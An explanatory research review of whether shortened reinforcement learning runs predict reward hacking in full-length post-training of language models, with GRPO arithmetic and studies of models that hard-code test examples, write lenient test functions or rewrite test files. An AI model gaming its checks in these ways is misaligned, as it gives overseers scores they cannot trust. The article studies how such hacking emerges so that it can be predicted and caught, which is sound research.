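# Shortened reinforcement learning runs as stand-ins for full-length post-training

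## What a shortened run keeps and what it cuts

Post-training is the training a language model receives after it has learned to predict text. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an update to the model's weights makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Repeating this until a model is ready for release can cost millions of dollars, so researchers often study a training procedure's effects at a smaller scale first, with a smaller model, fewer updates and fewer kinds of task. A shortened run is a reinforcement learning run with fewer updates or fewer kinds of task than the full-length run it stands in for.

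Much of the interest in shortened runs concerns reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. A shortened run that shows no reward hacking is reassuring only if the full-length run would show none either, and the cuts themselves may prevent the behavior.

### A task, a group of attempts and an update

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, trained small models on programming puzzles from the practice site LeetCode. One puzzle involves the endless string of digits formed by writing the counting numbers one after another (123456789101112...), and asks for a function that takes a number n and returns the nth digit. The prompt includes two worked examples (the third digit is 3, and the eleventh is 0, from the 10) and an instruction that the model's code should pass them.

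A rollout is one complete attempt by the model to write its function. By default, the model makes 16 rollouts for each of 16 puzzles, 256 in all, and then a single update, called a step, changes its weights.

An environment consists of a type of task, the tools available to the model and a program that scores every rollout. Here the program gives half a point if the code compiles, and three more if it passes either a hidden suite of tests, typically dozens of them, or just the examples in the prompt. Deng and colleagues deliberately left the second option in as a loophole. If the examples are n = 3 and n = 11, a two-line function that returns the expected answers, 3 and 0, without computing them earns the full 3.5 points.

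The training reward, the score the model learns from, is 3.5 points for both a real solution and the two-line fake. The true score is a more reliable measure that researchers keep out of training. Here it is whether the code passes the hidden tests, with no credit for passing only the examples. The training reward also uses the hidden tests, but passing them is only one of two ways to earn the three points, so the model never has to pass them. Many papers call the training reward the "proxy" reward and the true score the "gold" reward. An exploit is a particular method of reward hacking, such as hard-coding the examples. Deng and colleagues count a rollout as a hack in this environment only if it passes every example and none of the hidden tests, so they would miss a fake that passed one hidden test by luck.

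To turn scores into an update, Deng and colleagues used Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which is also the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its first widely known reasoning model. An older method, proximal policy optimization, relies on a second network to estimate how well an attempt ought to go. GRPO does without that network and compares each rollout with the other attempts at the same puzzle. Every rollout gets a number called its advantage:

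advantage = (score − mean score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose that two of 16 rollouts solve the digit puzzle, two hard-code the examples, and twelve compile but fail. The mean score is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.30. The two real solutions and the two hard-coded ones score equally high, so each gets an advantage of +1.73, while the other twelve each get −0.58. The update then makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the four high-scoring rollouts somewhat more probable and every token in the other twelve somewhat less probable.

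On a harder puzzle, fifteen of the sixteen rollouts might fail while one succeeds by hard-coding. That one rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, more than twice as much as before, because success is so rare in its group. If all sixteen fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Training doesn't reinforce an exploit that never appears in a rollout, however much reward it would have earned.

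Each training step changes the model only a little. GRPO limits how far an update can usefully shift the probability of any one token, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. While training R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference with the current model every 400 steps, so the drift the penalty allowed could add up over the run. A run shortened to 230 steps ends before the first replacement.

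### Why train a copy, and what it can leave out

The obvious reason to shorten a run is to save money. *MoE Proxy Models for Low-Cost Failure Reproduction and Diagnosis* (2026) gives figures for DeepSeek-V3.2, a mixture-of-experts model, which has many sub-networks but uses only a few for any given token. One reinforcement learning step took 512 Ascend processors about 50 minutes, or 426.7 processor-hours. Engineers needed to reproduce training failures with little enough compute to diagnose them, so the paper used a copy with fewer experts. A step on the copy took 64 processors about 12 minutes, or 12.8 processor-hours, which is one thirty-third of the processor time. Over 230 steps, the full model would need about 98,000 processor-hours and the copy about 3,000.

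Developers also test parts of their procedures on a smaller scale. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), on a family of models for long tasks with tools, includes a trial of a new grading method. The trial used only coding tasks and a batch size of 128, while the main run mixed several kinds of task and took 1,568 tasks per step. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used a model with 30 billion parameters to test whether extra training on code led to better reinforcement learning afterwards. The model in its product has 1.04 trillion parameters.

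Safety researchers have much the same aim but look for a different failure. If a training procedure teaches models to cheat, it is better to find out from a copy than from the finished product. Deng and colleagues go further and use small runs to predict when reward hacking would take over in runs that nobody has carried out.

"Smaller" can mean several things, though, and whoever makes the copy can choose each of them separately:

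- Parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model. Deng and colleagues trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion; MiMo-V2.6-Pro has 1.02 trillion, with 42 billion active at a time. This cut can leave the broad course of training intact. In *MoE Proxy Models*, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash with 64 and 32 experts followed the original's rise in reward and its drift from the reference, the larger copy more closely. Those curves do not separate honest reward from hacked reward.
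- Steps, which set how many times the model can change and then act on the change.
- Rollouts per step, a product of the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each. Deng and colleagues found that going from 16 attempts per puzzle to 32 or 64 can bring hacking on sooner, presumably because a rare exploit then has more chances to appear. Batch size affects honest learning too. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, saw small-batch runs stall early on outside benchmarks while their scores on held-out problems of the training kind kept rising.
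- Kinds of environment. Each SimHack run used one. Xiaomi's main run was 68% coding, 13% visual design, 12% general tool use, 4% cybersecurity and 3% following instructions in context.
- Length of each attempt. The SimHack models could write at most 1,536 tokens, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. R1-Zero could write 32,768, and when DeepSeek doubled that limit at step 8,200, accuracy and answer length both jumped. Xiaomi's rollouts averaged 110,000 to 150,000 tokens.
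- Other stages of training. DeepSeek-R1 went through imitation of example conversations, reinforcement learning, more imitation, and reinforcement learning again. Before its own reinforcement learning, Xiaomi trained its models on corrected examples of reward hacking from early experiments. A copy that skips such a stage may start out more inclined to cheat than the model it stands for.

The cuts in steps and in kinds of environment deserve the most suspicion, because they can remove the behavior that the shortened run is meant to test for. An update strengthens only what the model has already done, so an exploit has to appear in some rollout, outscore the other attempts in its group, and do so again over enough updates to become common. A run that stops before then produces a model that almost never cheats, even if a few hundred more steps would have made cheating routine.

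An exploit depends on a particular scoring program and set of tools. Deng and colleagues built a second environment from the same pool of puzzles. In it, the model is told that a function called run_tests() will evaluate its code, but is not shown the function. The exploit is to write its own lenient run_tests(), and hard-coding the examples earns nothing extra. Xiaomi's coding tasks allowed other exploits. In one task, the model had to fix a bug in the testing library pytest, and it installed a later release and read the fix there. A digit puzzle with no package installer or network access cannot bring out that behavior, however long the run.

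Developers have also seen problems that appear only after many steps. The second reinforcement learning stage for DeepSeek-R1 lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used scores from a model of human preferences only in the last 400, because it found that more steps with that signal may lead to reward hacking. Faults unrelated to reward hacking can also appear late. Cursor's engineers found that a fast approximation in the rounding of numbers made training diverge, but only after roughly a hundred steps, so a fifty-step trial would have missed it. In tests by Khatri and colleagues, a GRPO recipe modeled on DeepSeek's became unstable after 6,000 GPU hours, as too many answers reached the length limit.

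Short runs can still catch a good deal, because even a small model may quickly exploit an obvious loophole. In many of the SimHack runs, hacking takes over within a few hundred steps. Small runs also tend to use higher learning rates (the size of the change per update). Deng and colleagues used a default of 7 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 3 × 10⁻⁶ for R1-Zero and 5 × 10⁻⁷ in Khatri and colleagues' runs. These rates are only loosely comparable, since Deng and colleagues trained small add-on matrices and left the original weights unchanged, a technique that usually calls for higher rates. Still, with the starting model held fixed, changing the learning rate changes when hacking takes over.

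### How large the gap is

The SimHack dataset covers 325 runs, which took 75,399 steps and about 9,000 Nvidia A100 GPU hours in total. The average run took 232 steps and 28 GPU hours. Runs ranged from 13 GPU hours for the smaller model in the run_tests() environment to 74 for the larger model in the hard-coding environment, where each run lasted 400 steps.

Khatri and colleagues' largest run trained a model of 8 billion parameters for 7,400 steps and 100,000 GPU hours. It had 32 times as many steps as the average SimHack run and took about 3,600 times as many GPU hours. If anything, the second ratio understates the difference in compute, because the run used GB200 processors, which are newer and much faster. Most of the difference in GPU hours comes from the steps themselves, which each used 13.5 GPU hours, compared with 0.12 for SimHack. This was also a research run, and as a stand-in for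 the training of a developer's product, it keeps the number of steps but cuts the range of environments, since all its tasks were mathematics problems.

| Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Rollouts in total | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average run, Deng and colleagues | 232 | 256 (default) | 59,000 | 28 A100 hours |
| Largest run, Khatri and colleagues | 7,400 | 2,048 | 15 million | 100,000 GB200 hours |
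| R1-Zero, *DeepSeek-R1* | 10,400 | 512 | 5.3 million | 100,000 H800 hours |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro, *MiMo-V2.6* | 30 on a published timeline | 25,088 | 750,000 over those 30 | $2.6 million for the whole run |

The GPU hours for R1-Zero are Khatri and colleagues' figure. They describe their own batch of 2,048 as "prompts" in one place, but elsewhere compare it with a batch of 768 that counts completed answers (rollouts), so the 2,048 are probably rollouts too. If they are prompts, with 16 answers to each, the total would be 16 times as high.

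Post-training's share of computing has grown quickly. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) attributes 5,000 of 2.788 million GPU hours, or 0.2%, to post-training. DeepSeek released R1, built on the same base model, a month later. Its reinforcement learning took 147,000 GPU hours, about 5% of the pre-training figure, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The same book reports that the nonprofit institute Ai2 trained its Olmo 3.1 Think 32B with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 200 GPUs, which comes to 134,000 GPU hours if the GPUs were never idle. The book also puts single experimental runs in current scaling research at 10,000 to 100,000 GPU hours, so not every research run is tiny, though most of those with deliberately planted loopholes are, at least in Deng and colleagues' collection.

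Task counts differ about as much. Deng and colleagues drew on 992 puzzles in one environment and 950 in the other. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), which covers an earlier Xiaomi model, lists 90,000 real tasks for the coding agent alone, plus others for terminal work, web development and general tool use. A small pool also leads to repetition. At 16 puzzles a step, the average SimHack run goes through its whole pool nearly four times. R1-Zero went through its questions 1.6 times in 10,400 steps, and Cursor never trained on the same prompt twice.

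For many of the best-known models, there is little public information to compare a shortened run with. Cursor's report describes its infrastructure in detail, including how many virtual machines it can start per second, but its main text gives no total for steps, GPU hours or environments. The abstract of *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's performance partly to more post-training compute and large-scale generation of agent tasks, but doesn't quantify either. In his November 2025 essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord pointed out that OpenAI had removed the absolute amounts of compute from the chart that introduced o1, its first reasoning model. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pre-training. Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to that point but had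 not quite reached it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disagrees with Ord about how much the added compute helps, but it also describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin. If xAI's chart is a fair guide, R1's 5% is a poor estimate of what a full-length run involves today.

A published step count means little without the size of each step. Each of Xiaomi's steps used 25,088 rollouts and at least 2.7 billion tokens, and its timeline of hardware failures and other interruptions covers 30 steps. The average SimHack run has more than seven times as many steps as that timeline, but all its rollouts together would fill less than two and a half of Xiaomi's steps. Even if every answer had reached the 1,536-token limit, the whole run would have produced about 91 million tokens, roughly a thirtieth of what one Xiaomi step used. A finding that hacking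 "began at step 150" therefore cannot be applied to another set-up without at least the number of rollouts per step.

Converting everything into rollouts would not settle the matter either. The chance that a model finds an exploit depends on how many attempts it makes and how varied the tasks are, and the SimHack runs are very small on both counts. How far the exploit then spreads depends on updates, since each one changes what the model is likely to try next. So 232 modest steps could well reinforce an exploit more than two enormous ones.

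## How long a model takes to find and adopt an exploit

A run can end without reward hacking either because the model never found an exploit or because it found one with too few updates left to learn to use it regularly.

### The chance of finding it

Suppose that a model uses a certain exploit with probability p in any one rollout. The chance that N rollouts contain it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N

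which is close to Np as long as Np is small. Take p to be one in a million. A run of 200 steps with 256 rollouts each makes 51,200 rollouts, so the chance is about 5%, and nineteen such runs out of twenty would end without a single example for training to reinforce. A run of 10,000 steps with 2,048 rollouts each makes 20.5 million. That is enough for about twenty examples on average, and the chance of seeing none is roughly one in a billion.

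Repeating the short run is a poor remedy. It would take 59 repeats to get a 95% chance of seeing the exploit at least once, and the run where it appeared would have, on average, only about 100 steps left to reinforce it.

The formula assumes that p is the same for every rollout. But an exploit may be fairly likely on a few tasks and impossible on all the others, so a small pool of tasks may include none where it can occur. Training can also change p before the exploit first appears, because a model that learns to write different code will also make different mistakes.

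### What a single success is worth

Once an exploit does appear, GRPO can reward it heavily. Take a group of G rollouts in which one scores 1 and the others score 0. The mean score is 1/G. The successful rollout lies 1 − 1/G above the mean and each of the others lies 1/G below it, so the average squared deviation works out at (G − 1)/G², and the standard deviation is √(G − 1)/G. Dividing the success's lead by the standard deviation gives its advantage:

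(1 − 1/G) ÷ (√(G − 1)/G) = √(G − 1)

This advantage is about 3.9 for a group of 16 and 7.9 for a group of 64. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a paper on training recommender systems, computes the standard deviation with G − 1 in place of G, as some programs do. The advantage is then (G − 1)/√G, or 3.75 for a group of 16. The size of the reward gain cancels out in both versions, so if fifteen rollouts get the same score, the sixteenth has the same advantage whether an exploit raises its score by a tenth of a point or by three points.

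A rollout can have a large advantage without producing a large update. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the update from a group in which k of G rollouts succeed. The update points from the failures toward the successes, and its strength is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G. With one success in 16, that factor is 0.24, about half of the 0.5 for an evenly split group.

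Honest successes reduce the advantage a hack receives. If eight of the 16 rollouts solve the puzzle and a ninth hacks it, the hack gets an advantage of only 0.88, less than a quarter of what it would get if it were the only rewarded rollout. An exploit therefore gets the largest advantage on tasks that the model almost never solves.

Bay and Yearick's formula may also explain why more attempts at each puzzle can make hacking start earlier, as Deng and colleagues found. A rare exploit appears in a group of G attempts with probability of about Gp, and the push toward it is then √(G − 1)/G. Multiplying the two gives an average push per puzzle of p√(G − 1). Going from 16 attempts to 64 roughly doubles this average but requires four times as many rollouts.

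### From rare to common

Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, model how the success rate on a task changes over training. They had honest success in mind, but the same equation can describe an exploit if hacking is the only way to score. Write h for the share of rollouts that hack. Then

rate of change of h = c × h × (1 − h)

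where c depends on how much weight the training method gives the task and how far each update may move the model. If c is constant, the log-odds of hacking, ln(h/(1 − h)), rise by c at every step. They start at a large negative number and reach zero when half of the rollouts hack, which takes

ln((1 − p)/p) / c steps.

While hacking is rare, this means its rate grows by a roughly fixed percentage each step. With c = 0.05, an illustrative value, the rate rises by about 5% a step and doubles every 14 steps. If p starts at 0.0001, hacking reaches half of the rollouts after 184 steps. If p starts a hundred times lower, at 0.000001, this takes 276 steps, only 92 more.

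| Starting rate p | Chance of at least one example in 200 steps of 256 rollouts | Chance in 10,000 steps of 2,048 rollouts | Steps until half of rollouts hack, if c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.4% | over 99.9% | 184 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 40% | over 99.9% | 230 |
| 1 in 1 million | 5% | over 99.9% | 276 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.5% | 87% | 322 |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.05% | 19% | 368 |

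The last column barely changes from row to row because the simplified model ignores chance. It treats a one-in-a-million exploit as if a millionth of it appeared in every rollout and earned a millionth of the reward. In a real run with 256 rollouts a step, the first example would take 3,900 steps to arrive on average, and until then training would have nothing to reinforce. Heckel and colleagues account for this by measuring time differently. When successes are rare, most of the time is spent waiting for one, which takes about 1/p rollouts, where p is the chance of success in each rollout. By that measure, an exploit that is a hundred times rarer takes about a hundred times as long.

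The model also leaves out competition from honest solutions, and hacking on one puzzle may do little to encourage it on the next. In addition, c is not really constant. With groups of 16, GRPO gives a rare success about twice the weight of one that happens half the time, so growth should slow as hacking spreads. Penalties for drifting from the reference model slow it further. For reasons like these, the initial hack rate does not determine the onset of hacking, as Deng and colleagues found.

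### Comparing the model with real runs

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a post by a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, allows a rough check. The company trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to write a story about an ancient forest, and gave it extra reward for using a particular word without telling it about that reward. It did a separate run for each word, with 100 steps and a batch size of 128. The table shows how often the model used the word before training and how many steps passed before half of its stories contained it. The last column gives the value of c that the simplified model would need to match these results.

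| Word | Starting rate | Steps to 50% | c needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 0.22 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 0.23 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 0.12 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 0.13 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) | 0.06 |

If the log-odds rose at a constant rate, every value in the last column would be the same. The values are nearly equal for the two most common words, but the figure falls by about half for "ocean" and "copper" and by half again for "Tuesday". Prime Intellect attributes this to an early search phase, which takes up most of the time when the starting rate is below about 1%. If the batch size counts rollouts, "Tuesday" would at first have appeared only once every five steps. The lowest starting rates are imprecise because they correspond to one, two and three occurrences in 640 samples.

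For a run of fixed length, there is a frequency below which an exploit almost never leads to hacking, and shortening the run raises that frequency. "Tuesday" was 1,600 times as common as a one-in-a-million exploit, yet it failed to reach 50% within the run. Prime Intellect concludes that no level of rarity makes an exploit safe, which is true of any exploit with a nonzero chance of appearing if training time is unlimited.

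In the company's other runs, the model adopted the exploit more slowly when it could also earn more reward by getting better at the real task. The model had to write short texts that met a list of conditions, such as using no commas, and the secretly rewarded word was "silver". When it got credit only for meeting every condition, which it could hardly ever do, half of the texts contained "silver" after 38 steps. When it got partial credit for each of seven conditions, and so could steadily improve at the task, reaching that share took 77 steps.

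Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, counted how many rewards an exploit needs. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using another language model to judge its answers. Some such judges accept strings that contain no answer, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". For each of 14 kinds of fake answer, Lyu and colleagues multiplied the number of rollouts per step (256) by the rate at which the model produced the fake and by the share of those fakes the judge accepted. The product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of the run.

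In the experiment, onset was the first of two consecutive evaluations, ten steps apart, in which successful hacking was at least five percentage points above its starting level. The onset step was close to inversely proportional to exposure, so halving the exposure roughly doubled the wait. In the simplified model, by contrast, halving p adds a fixed 14 steps at c = 0.05. These results conflict less than they appear to, because exposure also includes the judge's acceptance rate, and an exploit that the judge often rejects should both earn its first rewards later and spread more slowly. Even so, the experiment does not support the idea that rarity delays onset by only a few dozen steps.

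In the main set of runs, each successful exploit had been rewarded between 234 and 804 times before its onset. A 10,000-step run with p at one in a million is expected to produce only about twenty examples, which might not be enough for onset unless the earliest ones raised the rate considerably.

Lyu and colleagues got these onsets only by first fine-tuning the model on examples of the fakes. Without that step, the model produced a fake of any of the 14 kinds in only 19 of 174,760 answers, and three runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Even if all 19 were of a single kind and the judge accepted every one, the model would receive about eight rewards in 300 steps. At that rate it would need about 8,400 steps to receive 234, which is longer than the largest run of Khatri and colleagues, though reinforcement along the way would reduce the number of steps. The three runs are therefore very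 weak evidence about what a full-length run would do.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the model solved about one time in six. On easy problems, which it solved about three times in four, exploits stayed rare even when exposure to them was well above the level that led to hacking on the hard ones. An accepted fake on a hard problem got about 2.6 times the advantage it got on an easy one, which fits the calculation for a lone success. The two sets of problems also came from different sources in different proportions, so difficulty may not explain all the gap.

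The first exploit to take over may also not last. Lyu and colleagues planted two fakes in each of six runs, one that the model produced more often and one that the judge accepted more often. The fake with the higher exposure took over first every time. In four runs that was the one the model produced more often, but in three of those four the other had replaced it by step 300. A shortened run can therefore show that a judge is exploitable but end with a different exploit than the full-length run would. Timing also depends on the type of flaw. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploitation began at substantially different times for different biases planted in a judge that grades against a list of criteria.

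### A failed attempt and a successful one

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried to produce reward hacking for study and mostly failed. Its *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Each type has its own flawed scoring program, and a secure program checks whether the code really works. Some exploits are trivial, such as putting a particular string in a comment. Others are hard for good open models, such as altering the test inputs while the scoring program is still using them to compute the expected answers. Every problem description contains a hint, presented as a specification, a log or an error message, from which the model could in principle work out the exploit.

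EleutherAI trained mainly the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's open Qwen 3 models. It tried giving the models a single attempt, giving them a second attempt with feedback, and varying the mix of exploits and the training settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all unless the prompt told them to look for reward hacks. In the one run that EleutherAI plots, the gap between the flawed program's score and the secure program's score grew about five times more slowly than the reward. The gap also overstates the hacking, because many of the cases in it were honest but buggy attempts that passed weak tests.

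*Steering RL Training*, a project from the research training program MATS, had the opposite result with a smaller model of the same family. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode puzzles for 200 steps, with 16 attempts per puzzle and 256 rollouts per step. As in Deng and colleagues' second environment, the model could exploit a loophole by writing its own run_tests(). Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run without countermeasures, hacks outnumbered correct solutions after about 80 to 100 steps. On a separate set of puzzles after training, the model hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the puzzle but also wrote its own test function.

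With a starting rate of 0.09% and 256 rollouts per step, the model attempted the exploit about once every four or five steps at first, so discovery was not the obstacle in this run. At a starting rate of one in a million, the same run would most likely have ended with no hacking. Even with this fairly easy loophole, a 50-step run would have ended before the exploit became widespread.

EleutherAI suspects that hacking learned on one problem does not readily transfer to others in Qwen 3 models, and its later experiment supports this. EleutherAI fine-tuned several models on 371 examples covering 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 other types. When told to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B each succeeded about 35% of the time. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS hacked in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%.

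The model family cannot be the whole explanation, though, since Qwen3-4B learned to overwrite its tests within 100 steps. The difference in environments probably matters as much. In *Steering RL Training* one exploit works on every puzzle, so each success reinforces behavior that also works on the next. EleutherAI's 750 problems include only about 29 for each type of exploit, so a model that learns one exploit gains nothing on most of the other problems. A developer's mix of tasks is probably closer to EleutherAI's collection, with many loopholes that each affect a small share of the work, but a full-length run also gives the model far more time to find them.

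### Estimating a rate too low to observe

If researchers could measure p when it is very small, they could compare it with the number of rollouts in a planned run and judge whether hacking is likely to start. In later work, EleutherAI tried to measure such small values using a statistical method called importance sampling. Researchers begin the model's reasoning with a few words that tend to lead to an exploit, let the model finish, and count how often it hacks. They then scale each hack down according to how unlikely the model was to write those opening words on its own. EleutherAI took the openings from a copy of the model fine-tuned on exploits so that they would sound natural.

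The paper tested the method on GPT-OSS-20B while teaching the model to hack by fine-tuning it on examples, which takes less compute and is more predictable than reinforcement learning. At the first checkpoint, plain sampling measured a hack rate of 0.00029, while the new method estimated 0.000000003. A run of 51,200 rollouts would produce about 15 hacks at the measured rate but almost certainly none at the estimated rate. The early estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low, and they came close to the true rate only once hacking was common enough to measure directly.

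The error arose because the prompted reasoning was about cheating from the first words, while the earliest real hacks mostly came about by accident, when ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the flaw. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the hacks came with no mention of exploiting, cheating or bypassing anything. By checkpoint 44, the figure was 17%. Four types of exploit, generally among the more complicated ones, did not appear until checkpoint 25 or later. A model that has stumbled on a simple exploit may therefore still need much more training to find a harder one.

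The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. Using only the first two or three checkpoints, EleutherAI could perfectly separate the six cases where hacking eventually passed 10% from the ten where it did not. But eight of those ten came from models EleutherAI had not trained on exploits, which makes the test much easier than predicting the course of a single reinforcement learning run.

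### Ways of bringing hacking forward

Few researchers can wait thousands of steps for an exploit to appear. Those studying reward hacking usually make it happen sooner, either by raising the rate at which the model exploits at the start of training or by making each successful exploit count for more. Both methods let researchers study what a model does once it has started to hack, but they change how the model comes to hack.

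The simplest method is to describe the exploit in the prompt. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used it at the UK AI Security Institute to repeat an experiment by Anthropic, this time with openly available models. In the prompt, they described three ways to fool the tests and told the model not to use them. All four of their models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, learned to hack under most settings. The step at which they learned to hack doesn't measure how long a model takes to find an exploit, because the prompt already described the exploits. A hint may also change what the model learns. Golechha and colleagues suspected that a model could copy the exploit's code when the prompt contained it, so they switched to descriptions in plain English.

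A habit learned with a hint may also depend on that hint. The fine-tuned Qwen model hacked often when told to and seldom otherwise. The effect of a prompt's wording is hard to predict. In *Steering RL Training*, a prompt that explained how run_tests() checks the code led to hacking in about 21% of answers after training, compared with 79% for the standard prompt, although the researchers tried the longer prompt only once. Prime Intellect told a model not to write about metals or metallic colors while secretly rewarding the word "silver", and the exploit took over at step 41 instead of step 64.

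Another approach is to teach the model about exploits before reinforcement learning begins. Golechha and colleagues trained their models on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as invented news articles and blog posts, that described the three exploits. The prompts during reinforcement learning contained no hints. This is closer to what could happen in practice, since a developer's training text may well include discussions of reward hacking. Before reinforcement learning, the models knew about the exploits but very rarely hacked without encouragement, though the original models had not done so at all. During reinforcement learning, with two runs per model, both Olmo models learned to hack and neither GPT-OSS model did.

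In two of the four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, the documents alone raised scores on tests of broader misconduct, before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had reported no such rise. Golechha and colleagues used only synthetic documents, without mixing in ordinary text, which may have made the effect stronger. Because of this effect, comparing the final model with the original cannot show how much of any misconduct came from learning to hack. Measuring that requires a second model trained on the same documents and put through the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed, which Golechha and colleagues also trained.

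Models learn to hack faster from examples than from descriptions, and they need few examples. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles that involved combining numbers to reach a target, along with the file that would test the answer. Only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% happened to be cheats. Most of these models began to exploit the tests within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Cheating peaked at 80% to 90% in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated.

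The examples may also have determined how the models cheated. Of the two models that Khalifa and colleagues examined closely, Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen the examples, nearly always rewrote the test so that it accepted anything. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat on its own, left the test alone and changed the target number to one it could reach. The models also differ in size, so the examples may not be what caused the difference. Even so, a monitor designed to catch the first model's cheating would miss the second's because it would check the wrong file.

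Researchers can also choose loopholes that are easy to find, or problems that are hard to solve honestly. Golechha and colleagues got more consistent hacking after moving to harder programming problems and keeping those that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much stronger model, solved only about 5% of the time. When honest solutions are that rare, few other attempts earn a reward, so an exploit gets close to the maximum advantage. Hacking is therefore likely to start earlier on very hard problems than it would in a run with more solvable tasks. Easy loopholes bias the result in the same direction. They also tend to be few and simple, and Golechha and colleagues suggest that a model may just memorize three tricks, whereas a wider variety might have taught it to look for loopholes in general.

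Finally, researchers can adjust the training method, instead of the tasks, so that the model explores more. To get a model to hack from documents alone, Golechha and colleagues had to increase the number of attempts per problem and loosen the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. These changes give a rare exploit more chances to appear and let it become common faster, so a step count from such a run does not apply to a run with ordinary settings.

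They also dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, after finding that hacking developed faster when the penalty was weaker. In a small number of comparisons, the penalty also seemed to affect the models' written reasoning. Models trained with it more often reasoned in writing about solving the problem honestly and then hacked anyway, while models trained without it tended to mention the hack. Removing the penalty to save time may therefore make hacking easier to spot in the model's reasoning than it would be in a run that kept the penalty.

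## Why the first part of a run can look sound

A flawed training reward does not always harm a model from the first step. In many experiments, the true score rises with the training reward for tens or hundreds of steps before falling, so a run that ends early can show real improvement and little or no reward hacking. Most of these experiments are small, lasting a few hundred steps, and the researchers usually planted the loopholes or knew where they were. The results are therefore better evidence for the order of these stages than for when a developer's run would reach them.

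### A formula for the rise and fall

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) fitted a formula to this pattern. They studied reward models, which are networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Human judgments were too expensive to collect in the numbers they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, then used a small model to provide the training reward and the large one to provide the true score.

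Gao and colleagues measured how far training had moved a language model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from its starting point:

KL = average of ln(probability of the answer under the trained model / its probability under the starting model)

The average is over answers the trained model writes. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. At a divergence of 20, a typical answer is about 500 million times as probable under the trained model as under the starting one. If that answer is 100 tokens long, each token is on average only about 22% more probable.

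With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

true score = d(α − β ln d)

where zero is the score of the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The slope of this curve is α − β ln d − β. Setting it to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, so the score peaks at

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and returns to zero at d = exp(α/β), which is always about 2.7 times as far out. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at d = 4.5 and is back to zero at d = 12.2. Past that point the model is worse than before training, although its training reward has gone on rising.

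The formula can also be written in terms of steps. Without a penalty for drifting, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If x is the length of a run divided by the number of steps to the peak, the true score is x(1 − ln x) times its peak value, whatever α and β are.

| Length of run, relative to the peak | True score, as a share of its peak |
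|---|---|
| One quarter | 60% |
| One half | 85% |
| At the peak | 100% |
| Twice | 61% |
| 2.7 times | 0% |

Suppose the true score in a full-length run peaks at step 1,000. A 500-step copy would show 85% of the best achievable gain and no decline. The gains would be slowing, but they also slow in training with a perfect reward.

A better reward model can make the early part of a run less informative. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a lower β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 10.3, which would take more than twice as many steps to reach. At d = 2 the two curves are still close, at 1.45 and 1.58. By d = 12.2 the curve for β = 0.4 has fallen back to its starting value, while the curve for β = 0.3 is still near its peak.

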